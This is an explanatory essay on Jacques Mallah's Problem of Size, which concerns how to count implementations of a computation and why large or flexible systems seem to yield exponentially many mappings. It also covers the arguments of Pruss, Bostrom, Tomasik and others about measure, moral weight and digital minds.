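# The problem of size in counting implementations of a computation

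## What is an implementation, and why count implementations at all?

The Problem of Size is a difficulty for theories that tie conscious experience to computation. On these theories, an experience arises wherever a physical system runs the right program, so the amount of that experience in the world should depend on how often systems run it. Jacques Mallah (2007) named the problem in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*. He noticed that there are exponentially more ways to read the same program into a large or flexible machine than into a small, rigid one.

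The question of how to count implementations arises even with one machine. Suppose a computer on a desk runs one program once, from start to finish. If asked how many times the program is running, nearly everyone would say once. But it is hard to find a definition of "running a program" that gives this answer, and the difficulty only shows up when the definition is spelled out.

### A box with two switches

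A box has two switches and a clock. Each switch can be up or down. At every tick, the first switch stays where it is, and a motor flips the second switch if the first is up and leaves it alone if the first is down.

A *computation* is a set of *formal states* with a rule that fixes which state follows which. The computation that suits this box has the formal states 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its rule keeps the first digit the same and changes the second digit at each step if the first is 1. Each digit is a *substate*, one component of a structured formal state.

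A *mapping* links the box to the computation by assigning physical states to formal ones, here "up" to 1 and "down" to 0. It need not cover everything that could happen to the box. A switch halfway between up and down gets no digit, and neither does a box whose motor has melted. As a baseline, *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* (Mallah, 2014) requires that a physical state map to at most one formal state, and it may map to none. If the physical changes follow the rule under this mapping, the box carries out the computation, and this is called an *implementation*.

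If the box starts with the first switch up and the second down, it goes through the states 10, 11, 10, 11 and so on. This sequence is a *run* of the computation. The same box gives a different run if it starts at 00.

Now build a second box whose motor flips the second switch at every tick, whatever the first switch is doing.

| Starting state | Next state under the rule | First box | Second box |
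|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 01 |
| 01 | 01 | 01 | 00 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If both boxes start at 10, they do exactly the same thing forever, and the top two rows never come up. Those rows describe *counterfactual transitions*, the steps a box would have taken had it started in another state. The second box's counterfactual transitions don't match the computation's, so Mallah denies that it implements the computation.

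Some accounts of implementation are less demanding. Schweizer, in a paper for the same 2014 convention, describes a simpler one that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which a system performs a computation if some mapping makes its physical transitions reflect the formal ones. Early versions of the idea did not always include counterfactual states. The philosopher David Chalmers required them in his reply to Putnam's claim that computation is far too easy to find in nature, and Mallah follows Chalmers.

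Mallah's 2007 list has five conditions for an implementation. There must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's states. The laws of physics must guarantee the right transitions from every starting state that the mapping covers. The system must actually begin in a state that maps to the first state of the run. It must also have a description, for example in terms of particle positions and velocities, that nobody has tailored to suit the desired answer. Finally, the mapping must be valid, which chiefly means that the physical variables behind one substate must not determine the values of the other substates. This last condition prevents a single four-position dial from counting as two separate bits, and it is the list's main answer to the argument that a rock computes everything.

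### Why one system computes many things

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on the role it plays in a system, not on what the system is made of. Computationalism is the more specific view that carrying out certain computations gives rise to conscious experience, whether neurons, transistors or colliding balls carry them out. Strictly, the experience belongs to a particular run of a computation. Mallah points out in a blog post, *Basic idea of an implementation* (2011), that the same type of brain in a different starting state might have a different experience, or none.

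The definition allows a system to implement more than one computation. If we consider only the first switch, the two-switch box implements a one-bit memory. If we leave every state with the first switch down unassigned and consider only the second switch, it implements a bit that flips at each step. If we reverse the labels, so that "up" means 0, it implements a computation in which the second digit changes when the first is 0. An observer can choose which of these facts about the box to discuss but cannot make any of them false. Mallah illustrates this with a rubber ball, which one person calls round and another calls rubber. Shagrir also observes that one system implements several computations at once, calls this simultaneous implementation in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, and uses it to argue that computational states depend on meaning for their identity.

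One system can also implement the *same* computation more than once. A crate containing two of the boxes, for example, implements their computation twice. Two arguments published before Mallah's preprint show that allowing this quickly causes problems.

In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) starts from a universe with a single mind, A, which he treats as a network of interconnected components. He then adds an exact duplicate, A*, far away, so that intuitively there are two minds. But each component of A can be paired with its twin in A*, and each pair treated as one component of a third system, A**. If the twins in a pair ever stopped matching, that component would count as broken and A** would count as dead. They always match, so A** has the same organisation and history as A, and a functionalist seems bound to call it a third mind. Pruss finds this absurd and concludes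 that standard functionalism is false.

Monton and Goldberg (2006), in *The problem of the many minds*, derive an even worse count of infinitely many indistinguishable minds from a single brain. They assume that mental properties depend on brain properties, that particles are extended in space, and that each particle consists of continuum-many points of "particle-stuff" that persist through time. If we pick one point from every particle in the brain, the chosen points move in nearly the same pattern as the particles, so on functionalist grounds they support the same mental life. We can make infinitely many such selections without using any point twice, and each gives another mind. Unlike Pruss, Monton and Goldberg do not think functionalists need to give up their view, but they count this among the problems functionalists have to deal with.

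Monton and Goldberg argue against the view that identical minds are one mind, which would avoid the counting problem because repetition would never add anything. They imagine two men, Fred and Ralph, who briefly have exactly the same daydream. There are two minds before and after the daydream, and it would be odd if one of them vanished during it and then came back. The example is persuasive for two separate people, but it leaves open whether overlapping or interlocked parts of one brain should also be counted separately.

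### Why anyone needs a number

A person could accept all this and still decline to count implementations. Mallah counts them because he thinks a computationalist theory makes no predictions otherwise. His post *Counting implementations* (2017) lists what such a theory must supply: which computations a physical system implements, which of them give rise to consciousness, what each such consciousness would observe, and how probable each type of observation is. The last item requires quantities. A universe with 100 adding machines and one multiplying machine contains the same kinds of computation as a universe with the numbers reversed, but the two universes are plainly different.

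The quantity in question is *measure*, the amount of a given type of conscious experience. Mallah takes it as proportional to the number of independent implementations of the corresponding computation. The effective probability of an observation is then its share of the total:

P(x) = M(x) / [M(x₁) + M(x₂) + … ]

where M stands for measure and the sum runs over all the observations that someone in the observer's position might be making. No randomness enters. The probability is the best guess open to an observer who may know everything about the physics but does not know which observer he is. Measure is the more basic of the two quantities, and its total can change: births raise it and deaths lower it, while the probabilities always add up to one.

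For separate machines, or separate people, all this reduces to a head count. Mallah (1998), in a mailing-list message headed "Re: hypotheses of everything; measure", imagines 900 people named Bob and 100 named Tom. Other things being equal, a typical observation has a 90 percent chance of belonging to a Bob, and it makes no difference whether the Bobs are identical to one another. How long they live does matter. If Bobs lived on average only 1/36 as long as Toms, their 900 would weigh as much as 25 full lives against the Toms' 100. (Mallah gives the Bobs' new share as 25 percent of the total. That is the ratio of Bobs to Toms, and the share is 20 percent.)

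We rarely need more than this in ordinary life, where an experiment has one outcome and everyone who looks sees it. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, however, every possible outcome occurs and has its observers, so a theory of how often people should see each outcome needs some way to weigh the observers. Mallah had this use in mind from the start. The question also arises in a classical setting, as with Pruss's duplicated mind.

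Proportionality is an assumption, and Mallah concedes in the 2017 post that the amount of consciousness might also depend on other features of a computation, such as its complexity. Infinite numbers are a further problem, because a ratio of two infinities has no definite value. He proposes counting within a finite region, taking the ratio, and letting the region grow without limit. Different ways of doing this can give different ratios, so the choice needs its own justification.

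### Two rules for the count

Mallah's first rule deals with simulation. Suppose a machine runs an emulator, a program that reproduces the workings of another computer, and the emulated computer runs a program that gives rise to an experience. The machine implements the emulator's computation, which in turn implements the conscious program, so the machine implements both. Counting every computation with an experience attached would then give two, one for the emulator and one for the program, although there is only one experience. Mallah therefore counts only *fundamental conscious computations*, those whose consciousness is not due merely to their simulating some other conscious computation, which includes the program but excludes the emulator.

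The rule allows for minds inside minds. If a person could imagine every step of a machine that had experiences, both the person and the imagined machine would count, because the person is conscious anyway. Mallah adds that no human is intelligent enough to do this. He considers the double counting easy to avoid, but applying the rule requires judging which level of a system is responsible for the experience, and he leaves the question of which computations are conscious to neuroscience and artificial intelligence. The rule also doesn't help with a machine that has many mappings to the same computation, since none of those mappings is a simulation of another.

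The second rule is for such cases. Suppose we wire a lamp to the second switch of the two-switch box so that the lamp is lit exactly when the switch is up. One mapping takes the second digit from the switch, and another takes it from the lamp. If both mappings leave out the cases where switch and lamp disagree, both follow the rule of the computation from every starting state they cover. The two implementations are not independent, because the box cannot be in state 10 according to the switch and in state 11 according to the lamp, so it seems wrong to count it twice.

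Mallah allows no subjectivity in the choice of mappings, so he cannot simply declare the switch to be the real one. Instead, he considers all valid mappings and finds the largest set whose members are all independent of each other. The measure is the size of that set. For the box with the lamp, the measure is one, whichever mapping goes into the set. With a second box that has no connection to the first, it is two. The set must be the largest because a set with a single member is always available, so without this requirement a planet full of computers could have a measure of one.

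The rule gives the intuitive answer for Pruss's duplicated mind. A and A* could have been in different states from each other, but A** could not have been in a different state from A, because any disagreement between A and A* would have killed A**. So A and A* form a set of two, and A** cannot be added to it.

The count now depends on what "independent" means, because too weak a condition lets the surplus mappings back in and too strong a condition merges implementations that should be counted separately.

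### Where the proposal comes from

The idea developed on the everything-list, an email discussion group, while Mallah was a graduate student. The 1998 message about Bobs and Toms already contains a version of independence, under which computers wired together are not independent implementations because nobody could change the starting conditions so that some of them went through different states from the rest. Two months later another list member, Wei Dai, wrote that if consciousness rests on computation, some computations must occur "more often" than others, and that nobody had formally defined what it means for a computation to occur. He leaned towards basing consciousness on information instead. Mallah (1999), in *The implementation problem*, replied that this has the same problem, since nobody had defined when a physical system contains the right information either.

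Mallah made the full proposal in the 2007 preprint, which his later paper lists as an unpublished manuscript. He contributed that later paper to a symposium on computing and philosophy at Goldsmiths, University of London, in April 2014. His deposit record marks it as refereed, but it is mostly about what an implementation is and covers counting only in a short section near the end. His most recent statements are blog posts. In the last of them, *Independence Criteria for Implementations* (2017), he labels one of three candidate criteria a work in progress. So the proposal has had little formal review, especially the part about counting.

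In the 2014 paper, Mallah calls the assignment of probabilities an open question and explains why it is harder than defining implementation. A definition of implementation must not imply that trivial systems compute everything, which rules out many candidates. Counting has few such requirements, because all the implementations in question exist in the system and no experiment can reveal how many there are.

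## How does the number of mappings grow with size and flexibility?

The definition of an implementation sets no minimum on how many physical states a mapping must cover. Mallah introduced the Problem of Size in 2007 with an example that shows how many mappings this allows.

### A switch with spare positions

Suppose every switch in a machine can take any whole-number value from -n to +n. Before the machine starts, someone sets each switch to +s or -s, using the same s for all of them. Each switch then acts as a bit, since only its sign affects the calculation, and the results are also +s or -s.

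We can rebuild the two-switch box this way with n = 3 and s = 2, where a positive value stands for 1 and a negative value for 0. Zero has no sign, so no mapping uses it. The motor now reverses the sign of the second switch if the first is positive. A box that starts at (+2, -2) therefore alternates between (+2, -2) and (+2, +2), which is the run 10, 11, 10, 11.

The obvious mapping looks at the signs and ignores the magnitudes. But another mapping might recognise only switches at magnitude 2 and assign nothing to any other state of the box. In general, each mapping can have its own list of magnitudes that it recognises. The list must contain 2, because otherwise the box would not start in a state that the mapping covers. Magnitudes 1 and 3 are optional, so there are four mappings:

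| Magnitudes on the list | Box at (+2, -2) | Box at (+1, -1) | Box at (+3, -3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | unassigned | unassigned |
| 1, 2 | 10 | 10 | unassigned |
| 2, 3 | 10 | unassigned | 10 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The list must contain s, but each of the other n - 1 magnitudes can be included or left out, so there are 2^(n-1) mappings, whatever the value of s. There are 512 mappings when n = 10 and about 6.3 × 10^29 when n = 100. Each extra magnitude doubles the count, although the machine still does exactly the same calculation.

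All of these mappings pass the usual tests. For example, under the mapping that uses the list with 1 and 2, if the box had started at (+1, -1), it would have moved to (+1, +1). The mapping translates this as 10 followed by 11, as the rule requires. If the box had started at (+3, -3), the mapping would have assigned it no formal state, so no transition could have broken the rule. A box that starts on the list stays on it, because the motor never changes a magnitude. The two digits are also still separate substates, because the position of the first switch determines the magnitude of the second but not its sign, and the digit depends only on the sign.

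A list such as 1, 3, 6, 11 and 15 looks contrived, so one might require a mapping to recognise an unbroken range of magnitudes. This slows the growth a great deal but doesn't reduce the count to one. The range can begin at any of the s magnitudes from 1 to s and end at any of the n - s + 1 magnitudes from s to n, so there are s(n - s + 1) unbroken ranges. With n = 100 and s = 50, one machine doing one calculation still has 2,550 mappings. In the small example, this requirement excludes none of the four mappings.

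We also can't just require mappings to cover every physical state. Mallah points out that a computer needs a suitable environment, since an incoming bullet would ruin any long calculation. If the transitions have to be completely reliable, the mapping must leave out circumstances where they would fail. So even an ordinary computer needs a partial mapping, and once we allow partial mappings, there are a great many of them.

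Ordinary computers have the same kind of slack as the switches. Pruss mentions in passing that a range of voltages can stand for a 0 or a 1 in a real machine, so the exact voltage within the range corresponds to the magnitude. If voltage varies continuously, the number of possible lists is infinite.

The simplest policy is to count every valid mapping anyway. Mallah includes it for completeness as MCII #0, the first of three candidate criteria. (MCII stands for "Measure Counting Implementation Independence".) He thinks the machine with the switches obviously performs its computation once, not 2^(n-1) times. The policy wouldn't help with quantum mechanics either, because the Born rule makes the probability of an outcome proportional to the squared amplitude of its part of the wavefunction, and the number of possible lists has nothing to do with amplitude.

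### Channels, parts of a ball and reflected light

Mallah's 2017 post *Counting implementations* describes a computer that uses collisions between balls as logic gates. The balls could pass through several parallel channels but use only one. A mapping must include the channel in use and can include or leave out each of the others. With N channels, there are N - 1 free choices and therefore 2^(N-1) mappings. The post describes the growth only as exponential. The formula comes from *Independence Criteria for Implementations*, published two weeks later, where Mallah applies it to a related system whose channels can be added together.

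A mapping can include a channel with no balls in it. If a mapping includes channels 1 and 2, a ball at a given point along either channel stands for the same digit. The balls are in channel 1, so channel 2 contributes nothing to the actual run. But if the balls had started in channel 2, the mapping would have assigned the same formal states in the same order. The channel number plays the same role here as the magnitude of the switch did earlier.

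An unused channel adds to the count only if it would have worked if a ball had started in it. If we fill channel 2 with cement, any mapping that covers balls starting there gets their transitions wrong and is no longer valid, so the number of mappings falls by half. With ten channels, filling the nine unused ones reduces the number from 512 to 1, even though no ball was going to use them.

The balls themselves allow more mappings. Each small part of a ball moves with the rest of it, so a mapping can take its digit from the position of any one part. If the machine has m balls and we divide each into k parts, there are k^m ways to choose one part from each ball, or 10^20 for ten balls of 100 parts each. Mallah doesn't give a formula for this case, but he describes the combinations as an exponential multitude and holds that each has the right causal behaviour "given appropriate restrictions".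 The main restriction is presumably that the balls stay whole, since a loose fragment would not deflect another ball in the same way.

One could object that a fragment of a ball doesn't really cause anything. Monton and Goldberg answer the same objection about the points inside a particle with a counterfactual. If one point in particle A had moved in a different direction, the whole of A would have moved with it, because A is indivisible, and particle B would not have been deflected. So the point stands in the same causal relations as the particle. This answer applies to billiard balls only as long as they don't break.

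Monton and Goldberg are more cautious than Mallah about overlap. They count selections that share no points and take no position on those that do. For balls of 100 parts each, their policy would allow 100 mappings at a time, one for each part of a ball, instead of 10^20. The exponential growth comes from using the same part of one ball in many different combinations.

The ball-part mappings are also harder to tell apart than the lists of magnitudes. If we ignore every case in which a ball breaks, following one part of the ball gives the same digits in the same circumstances as following another. Only the matter that supplies the digit differs. Someone who thinks a mapping is only an assignment of physical states to formal states could say that these are all one mapping. That reply doesn't work for the switches or the channels, where one mapping covers circumstances that another leaves out.

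Mallah's last example is the light that reflects off a ball. The light depends on where the ball was, so a mapping can use the light in place of the ball, "at least for final computational states". The restriction to final states makes sense because the reflected light has no noticeable effect on later collisions. It would be strange to treat the light as a cause of the next step, but a final state has no next step to cause. If the answer has eight digits and each can come from a ball or from its light, there are already 2^8 = 256 ways to read the answer from the system, some of which use light that has left the machine.

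### Telling size from flexibility

Mallah introduces the problem as one about the "size or flexibility" of a system and treats the two together, but they are different properties. A system is larger, in the relevant sense, if it contains more matter from which a mapping can take its digits. It is more flexible if it would still have worked in more states.

| Example | What differs between mappings | Source of the extra mappings | Number of mappings |
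|---|---|---|---|
| Switches with n magnitudes | Which magnitudes they recognise | Flexibility | 2^(n-1) |
| N channels, one in use | Which unused channels they include | Both | 2^(N-1) |
| m balls of k parts | Which part of each ball they follow | Size | k^m |
| Light from m balls at the last step | Whether each digit comes from ball or light | Size | 2^m |

The switches are a case of pure flexibility. Welding on a stop so that they can't go past magnitude 2 halves the number of mappings without removing any matter from the box. The parts of a ball are a case of pure size, since dividing a ball more finely in thought doesn't give the machine any new way to work. An extra channel adds matter, but it also has to be a place where the computation could have happened.

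The effects of size and flexibility can also multiply. In Mallah's example, all the switches share one magnitude. If the machine also worked with mixed magnitudes, a mapping could have a separate list for every switch, and m switches would have 2^(m(n-1)) mappings. The rebuilt box, with two switches and n = 3, would have 16 mappings instead of 4. A machine with 100 switches and n = 100 would have about 10^2980.

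Dropping the requirement about counterfactual transitions would make the problem worse, even though flexibility is about what would have happened. The cement reduced the count only because mappings that covered the blocked channels failed this requirement. Without it, those mappings would be valid again, and so would mappings that covered states in which the machine had never worked.

### Duplicated minds

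Pruss's duplicated mind shows how the number of mappings grows with size. The composite A** contains all the matter of A and its distant twin A*, and it works in fewer circumstances than either because it counts as dead as soon as they differ. Pruss stops at two copies, which give three minds, but the construction extends to any number, since any group of copies can form a composite that counts as dead if any two members differ. N copies therefore give 2^N - 1 minds, one for each non-empty group, so three copies give seven minds and ten give 1,023.

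In the paper that Mallah (2014) cites as *Functionalism and Counting Minds*, Pruss allows the functionalist only one alternative to counting three minds, which is to count one. Someone might object that A isn't a mind because it is physically part of A**, and perhaps one mind can't contain another. But if that rules out A, it must also rule out A*, which leaves only A** and means that duplicating a person would have produced no extra mind.

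A functionalist might instead say that the larger system loses its status, which would leave the intuitive total of two. Pruss answers with a thought experiment in which a miniature person replaces one tiny component of a brain, does its simple job reliably, and has plenty of time for other interests. By functionalist standards the brain still has its mind, since how a component works doesn't matter as long as it does its job. The miniature person has a mind too, so one mind can contain another and both still count as minds.

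A more natural objection is that A** isn't one system, because its two halves are unrelated. Pruss replies that the parts of a system can be scattered. For example, when one computer emulates another's processor component by component, it might store the state of a single component, a number from 0 to 7, as three binary digits on three different memory chips. The state of A** also depends on both halves, because a change in A that A* did not share would kill A**.

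Pruss then argues for the same result from the other direction, starting with one electronic mind. We add a second chip next to each chip, doing the same thing, and run a second wire alongside each wire. A functionalist who accepts that a mind survives having its parts replaced by equivalent ones should accept that it survives this. We then paint one chip and one wire in each pair red and the others blue, and cut through the solder joints one at a time until red parts connect only to red and blue only to blue. Each cut leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged. At the end there are two complete circuits that share only their connections to the outside world. If there was one mind before the cutting and two after it, some cut must have made the difference, and Pruss sees no non-arbitrary way to say which. He concludes that the functionalist has to accept that the original mind still exists,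 along with two new ones.

Pruss acknowledges that the argument assumes deterministic components. If each twin in a pair behaves partly at random, the twins will sometimes behave differently and the pair will break, so A** won't have the same transition probabilities as A. A functionalist could escape the argument by holding that every conscious mind made of matter must contain a random component. Pruss considers that a very strong claim, since it would have to be true of all possible minds, not just human ones.

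Even if the argument is sound, the fault may lie only in the way of counting and not in functionalism. Nick Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) starts from a similar case and argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, as Pruss also believes. Pruss gives up standard functionalism, while Bostrom assumes computationalism and asks what the number of experiences implies about what it is to implement a computation.

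## Why not accept that large or flexible systems count for more?

We could accept all the extra mappings. A machine whose switches have a wide range would then have more experience than the same machine with switches of narrower range. If the difference were enormous, we would have learned something surprising about experience. The definition of an implementation doesn't rule this out.

Mallah rejects the view that large or flexible systems count for more, but he gives his reasons very briefly. He calls a single count obvious and says "it is to be hoped" that minor details of a conscious being's construction don't affect its measure so strongly. Otherwise, he argues, a "large switch brain" would be equivalent to a large population and could rightfully demand matching voting rights and power. In *Independence Criteria for Implementations*, he adds that human observations are also evidence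 against a measure that depends very steeply on brain size or flexibility.

Mallah objects that the extra measure is implausible, that it would upset political equality, and that it conflicts with what we observe. These objections are independent of each other, and some are stronger than others.

### Minor details of construction

It seems implausible that every mapping carries its own experience. If it did, adding a metal stop that no switch ever touched could halve a being's experience without changing its thoughts or behaviour at all.

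But computationalists already have to accept that small, idle parts can matter. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind together with its virtual surroundings. He imagines a plane along the length of each wire, with no current crossing it. He then replaces the plane with a thin sheet of insulation, divides the memory registers and logic gates in the same way, and pulls the two halves of the machine apart. There are now two computers and, if duplicated brains have two experiences, two streams of experience. Bostrom concludes that the second stream began when the insulation was added, because imagining a plane can't have created it and the halves were already working separately before they were moved apart.

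The insulation changed what the machine could have done but not what it was doing, since no current was crossing the plane. Before it was added, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves of the machine could have taken different inputs and computed different things.

If Bostrom is right, a few sheets of insulation can double the amount of experience, so Mallah can't rely on a general principle that minor details never multiply it. He could still argue more narrowly that the extra experience is implausible when nothing in the machine could have behaved independently, whatever the size of the modification. The insulation allows the two halves to behave independently, but giving a switch a wider range creates no such independence. The switch is either positive or negative, and every mapping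 that recognises its magnitude must read the same sign.

To some people, sliding insulation into the wires seems too slight a change to create a second mind's worth of experience. They conclude that perhaps each half has half the experience of the original, and that the original had twice as much as a machine half its size. Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering, sets out this reasoning in *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?* and cites Almond, who holds that more redundant hardware gives a mind more value. Tomasik himself leans towards Bostrom's view that the thickness of the wires matters little or not at all.

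### Linear and exponential dependence

Almond's position is a real alternative to Mallah's, but it doesn't support counting every mapping. It is appealing because splitting a machine leaves the total unchanged, which requires the total to be proportional to size.

Suppose each wire consists of 200 strands, and we count one implementation for every group of strands that a mapping could follow throughout the machine. That gives about 1.6 × 10^60 implementations. If we use insulation to split the machine into two computers with 100 strands per wire, each has about 1.3 × 10^30, or 2.5 × 10^30 in all. The insulation would have destroyed nearly all the experience. Someone who thought that adding the insulation changed little should find this even worse than Bostrom's doubling.

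Small differences between machines also have very different effects under the two kinds of dependence. The table compares pairs of machines that differ only in the number of magnitudes their switches can take.

| Magnitudes in the smaller machine | Magnitudes in the larger machine | Ratio of measures if linear | Ratio of measures if every list counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 | 1,024 |
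| 100 | 101 | 1.01 | 2 |
| 100 | 200 | 2 | about 1.3 × 10^30 |

Under the exponential rule, a machine with only 34 magnitudes has a count of about 8.6 billion, slightly more than the number of people alive.

People who think larger brains matter more morally don't defend anything this steep. Tomasik reports an argument from Robert Wiblin about a "Mouse+", which has the brain of a mouse plus a lot of extra machinery. It can do everything the mouse can and more, so perhaps the extra should count for something. This is a reason to rank Mouse+ above the mouse, but it doesn't settle how far above. Tomasik also considers that larger brains carry out more operations in parallel, which suggests that moral weight should grow more nearly in proportion to brain size. The steepest rule he mentions uses the square of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons would quadruple the weight. It is based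 on an analogy with a telephone network, whose value grows with the number of possible connections.

Tomasik's own rough suggestion is to weight an animal by its number of neurons raised to a power between 0 and 1, perhaps 2/5. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, so at that power a human would count about 100 times as much. One of his reasons is that small brains are efficient. He quotes a comparison in which researchers listed 59 distinct behaviours for honeybee workers and only 22 for North American moose. He remains undecided, though, and also takes seriously the view that every animal counts equally, because a shock that produces only a few pain signals may be overwhelming to a snail that has few other signals.

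Having more neurons is also different from having bigger ones. Tomasik discusses Ned Block's thought experiment in which the people of China, equipped with radios, each play the part of a neuron. If the resulting system does just what an ordinary brain does, Tomasik sees no clear reason to give it more weight because its materials are larger. A brain built from large switches is similar, because it performs the same operations as one built from small switches. Someone could think a human matters more than a cockroach and still give the large switches no extra weight.

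The idea in this debate closest to Mallah's problem is that a brain contains many conscious subjects. *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?* (Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules, 2022) examines the hypothesis that parts of a brain have conscious states that the subject who makes verbal reports cannot access. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million. If the number of conscious subsystems is proportional to the number of neurons, a human has roughly 400 times as many as a chicken, and relieving a human's pain could be 400 times as important as relieving a chicken's.

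Fischer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false. According to standard functionalism, a state is conscious only if it has the right relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. A group of human neurons isn't organised like a fruit fly's brain just because it contains the same number of cells. The extra neurons in a large brain may make perception more precise without repeating the functions that give rise to feeling.

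Their figure of 400 also assumes, in a footnote, that the subsystems don't overlap. If we divide 86 billion neurons into separate groups of 10,000, we get 8.6 million groups. If the same neuron can belong to many groups, there are more than 10^73,000 ways to choose 10,000 neurons. Nearly all of these groups would be a useless scattering of cells, but the comparison shows that the linear growth comes from ruling out overlap. Monton and Goldberg similarly counted only selections that shared no points. So a person who accepts that size matters still needs a rule about which overlapping systems to count separately.

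### Votes for a large switch brain

The political objection instead starts from a conclusion we would not like. Mallah expresses it as a hope, which isn't usually evidence. Tomasik (2009), in *Sentience and brain size*, asks whether men would have more intense emotions than women if sentience depended on brain size, and whether we should worry less about pain in children. He answers "Maybe", since "politically unpopular ideas needn't be incorrect."

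Bostrom, however, has already argued from ethics to the amount of experience. He gives ethical consequences as a reason to reject the view that two identical brains share a single experience. If they did, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no objection to doing it, at least on hedonistic grounds. And in an infinite universe where every possible brain state already exists somewhere, nothing we did could cause any pain.

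This works better for pain than for votes. If we are confident that copying the suffering brain would do further harm, and pain is the only relevant harm, we have some reason to think that the copy adds pain. Votes don't depend on experience in the same way. Children have experiences but no vote, and someone who sleeps four hours a night gets no more votes than someone who sleeps nine. So we could be certain that the large switch brain should not outvote a country and still have no idea how much experience it has.

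The political objection would be stronger if there were no fact about the amount of experience. Tomasik takes roughly this position. He regards the amount of conscious emotion as a measure that we choose on moral grounds, which would make an unacceptable consequence a good reason to choose differently. But Mallah can't use this defence, because he needs measure to determine how likely observers are to see each result of an experiment, and those probabilities can't depend on what we would like the voting rules to be.

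The obvious reply to Mallah is to give each person one vote, whatever their measure. We already do something like this without knowing anyone's measure. Mallah suggests that male and female brains might produce different numbers of conscious experiences per unit of time, and he doesn't conclude that one sex should have more votes. Tomasik points out that someone who gave larger brains more weight in principle could still support legal equality for practical reasons. Ranking people creates hostility, and claims that some humans are superior to others have caused immense suffering.

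Tomasik also describes a scientist who moves half of someone's brain into another body and rewires both halves so that each person can live independently. The law would then recognise two people, with two votes and twice the government payments. A large switch brain has one body and one set of opinions, so by the same standard it gets one vote. A real population may need many votes because its members can disagree, but the implementations in a large switch brain would always vote the same way because they must all be in the same state.

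One vote per person is harder to apply to minds that run as software. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that such minds could be copied quickly wherever there was hardware to run them, and could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. If each copy were a person with a vote, the copies would soon have a majority. Shulman and Bostrom also note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. The rule prevents a mind from getting extra votes for having wider switches, but it doesn't solve the problem of copies, which are separate implementations by Mallah's standard.

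Shulman and Bostrom discuss the growth in numbers under "super-beneficiaries", their term for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this confuses one individual who benefits more than any human with a large group whose members together benefit more. Mallah makes a similar jump when he treats a single brain with a large measure as equivalent to a population.

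By 2017 Mallah had become less dismissive of the political consequences. In *Counting implementations* he writes that if some brain structures have more consciousness than others, someone could argue that those brains deserve more privileges. He thinks this matters for whether humans can live peacefully with AIs that may be conscious. He says the question may be dangerous to study, but that a sufficiently intelligent AI could study it anyway, so humans might do well to study it first. This reasoning is more sensible than the 2007 preprint's because it settles the amount of consciousness before asking what privileges should follow.

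### When welfare is added up

Equal votes don't settle who should receive help. On a total utilitarian view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it, so a pain that occurs in many independent experiences counts many times. A total utilitarian can support equal votes as a useful institution but can't ignore measure when deciding whose pain to relieve.

The exponential count then has extreme results. Suppose a being whose switches have 100 magnitudes has a mild headache, only a billionth as bad as the worst agony a human can feel. If all 6.3 × 10^29 mappings count, the headache is tens of billions of times worse than everyone alive suffering that agony. Giving each switch one more magnitude would double the number of mappings, and so double the strength of the being's claim to pain relief.

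Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from resources than others lose, as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom argue that most other reasonable moral views face a milder version of the problem, because such a being could have a stronger claim to state aid or natural resources even if nobody may violate human rights on its behalf. Their argument doesn't depend on strange mappings. For example, they suppose that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds might also think thousands of times faster than humans. In a footnote, they suggest that a larger, "more conscious" mind could contain a greater amount of maximally intense pleasure.

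Shulman and Bostrom don't treat these consequences as evidence that the experiences would not exist. They warn that ignoring such beings could be a moral catastrophe and that deferring to them naively could be disastrous for humanity. They propose reforming norms and institutions and planning in advance which kinds of digital minds to create. If the large switch brain did have an enormous measure, a utilitarian could likewise choose not to build one.

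The difference between linear and exponential growth matters even more under uncertainty. In one example, Fischer and colleagues give a probability of 0.2 to each of the two premises behind conscious subsystems. The expected number of subjects in a human brain, relative to a chicken's, is then 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 × 1, or about 17. Low probabilities can therefore limit a linear effect, but they limit an exponential one much less. If we give a probability of one in a trillion to the idea that every mapping counts, the machine with 100 magnitudes still has an expected measure of more than 10^17.

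Fischer and colleagues advise against acting on conscious subsystems for now, partly because the probabilities are so fragile and partly because someone could invent an opposite theory on which small brains matter most. The same advice would keep us from acting on the headache case. But the advice is about how to decide under uncertainty, and it leaves open whether the extra experiences exist.

### What observers find themselves to be

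Only the observational objection treats the size of measure as something evidence could show we had wrong. *Independence Criteria for Implementations* states this objection in half a sentence, but we can reconstruct the argument from Mallah's treatment of probability as a share of the total measure. If measure rises exponentially with brain size, nearly all of it belongs to the largest brains, and observers with those brains should make almost all observations.

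We can test this by comparing people. Tomasik gives the difference between men's and women's brains as about 4 billion cells. Suppose, as a crude version of the exponential rule, that each extra cell doubles the number of mappings. A man's measure would then exceed a woman's by a factor of 2^(4,000,000,000), a number with about 1.2 billion digits. Any woman would have overwhelming evidence against the rule just from observing that she is a woman, as would any man who found that his brain was not among the very largest.

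The same test can't detect linear dependence on neuron count. If people average 86 billion neurons and there are equal numbers of men and women, linear dependence would give women about 49 percent of the measure instead of 50. Mallah uses the mirror to show how weak such evidence is. He says that even if the true probability of being female were 75 percent, each person could check only once and would learn little from the result.

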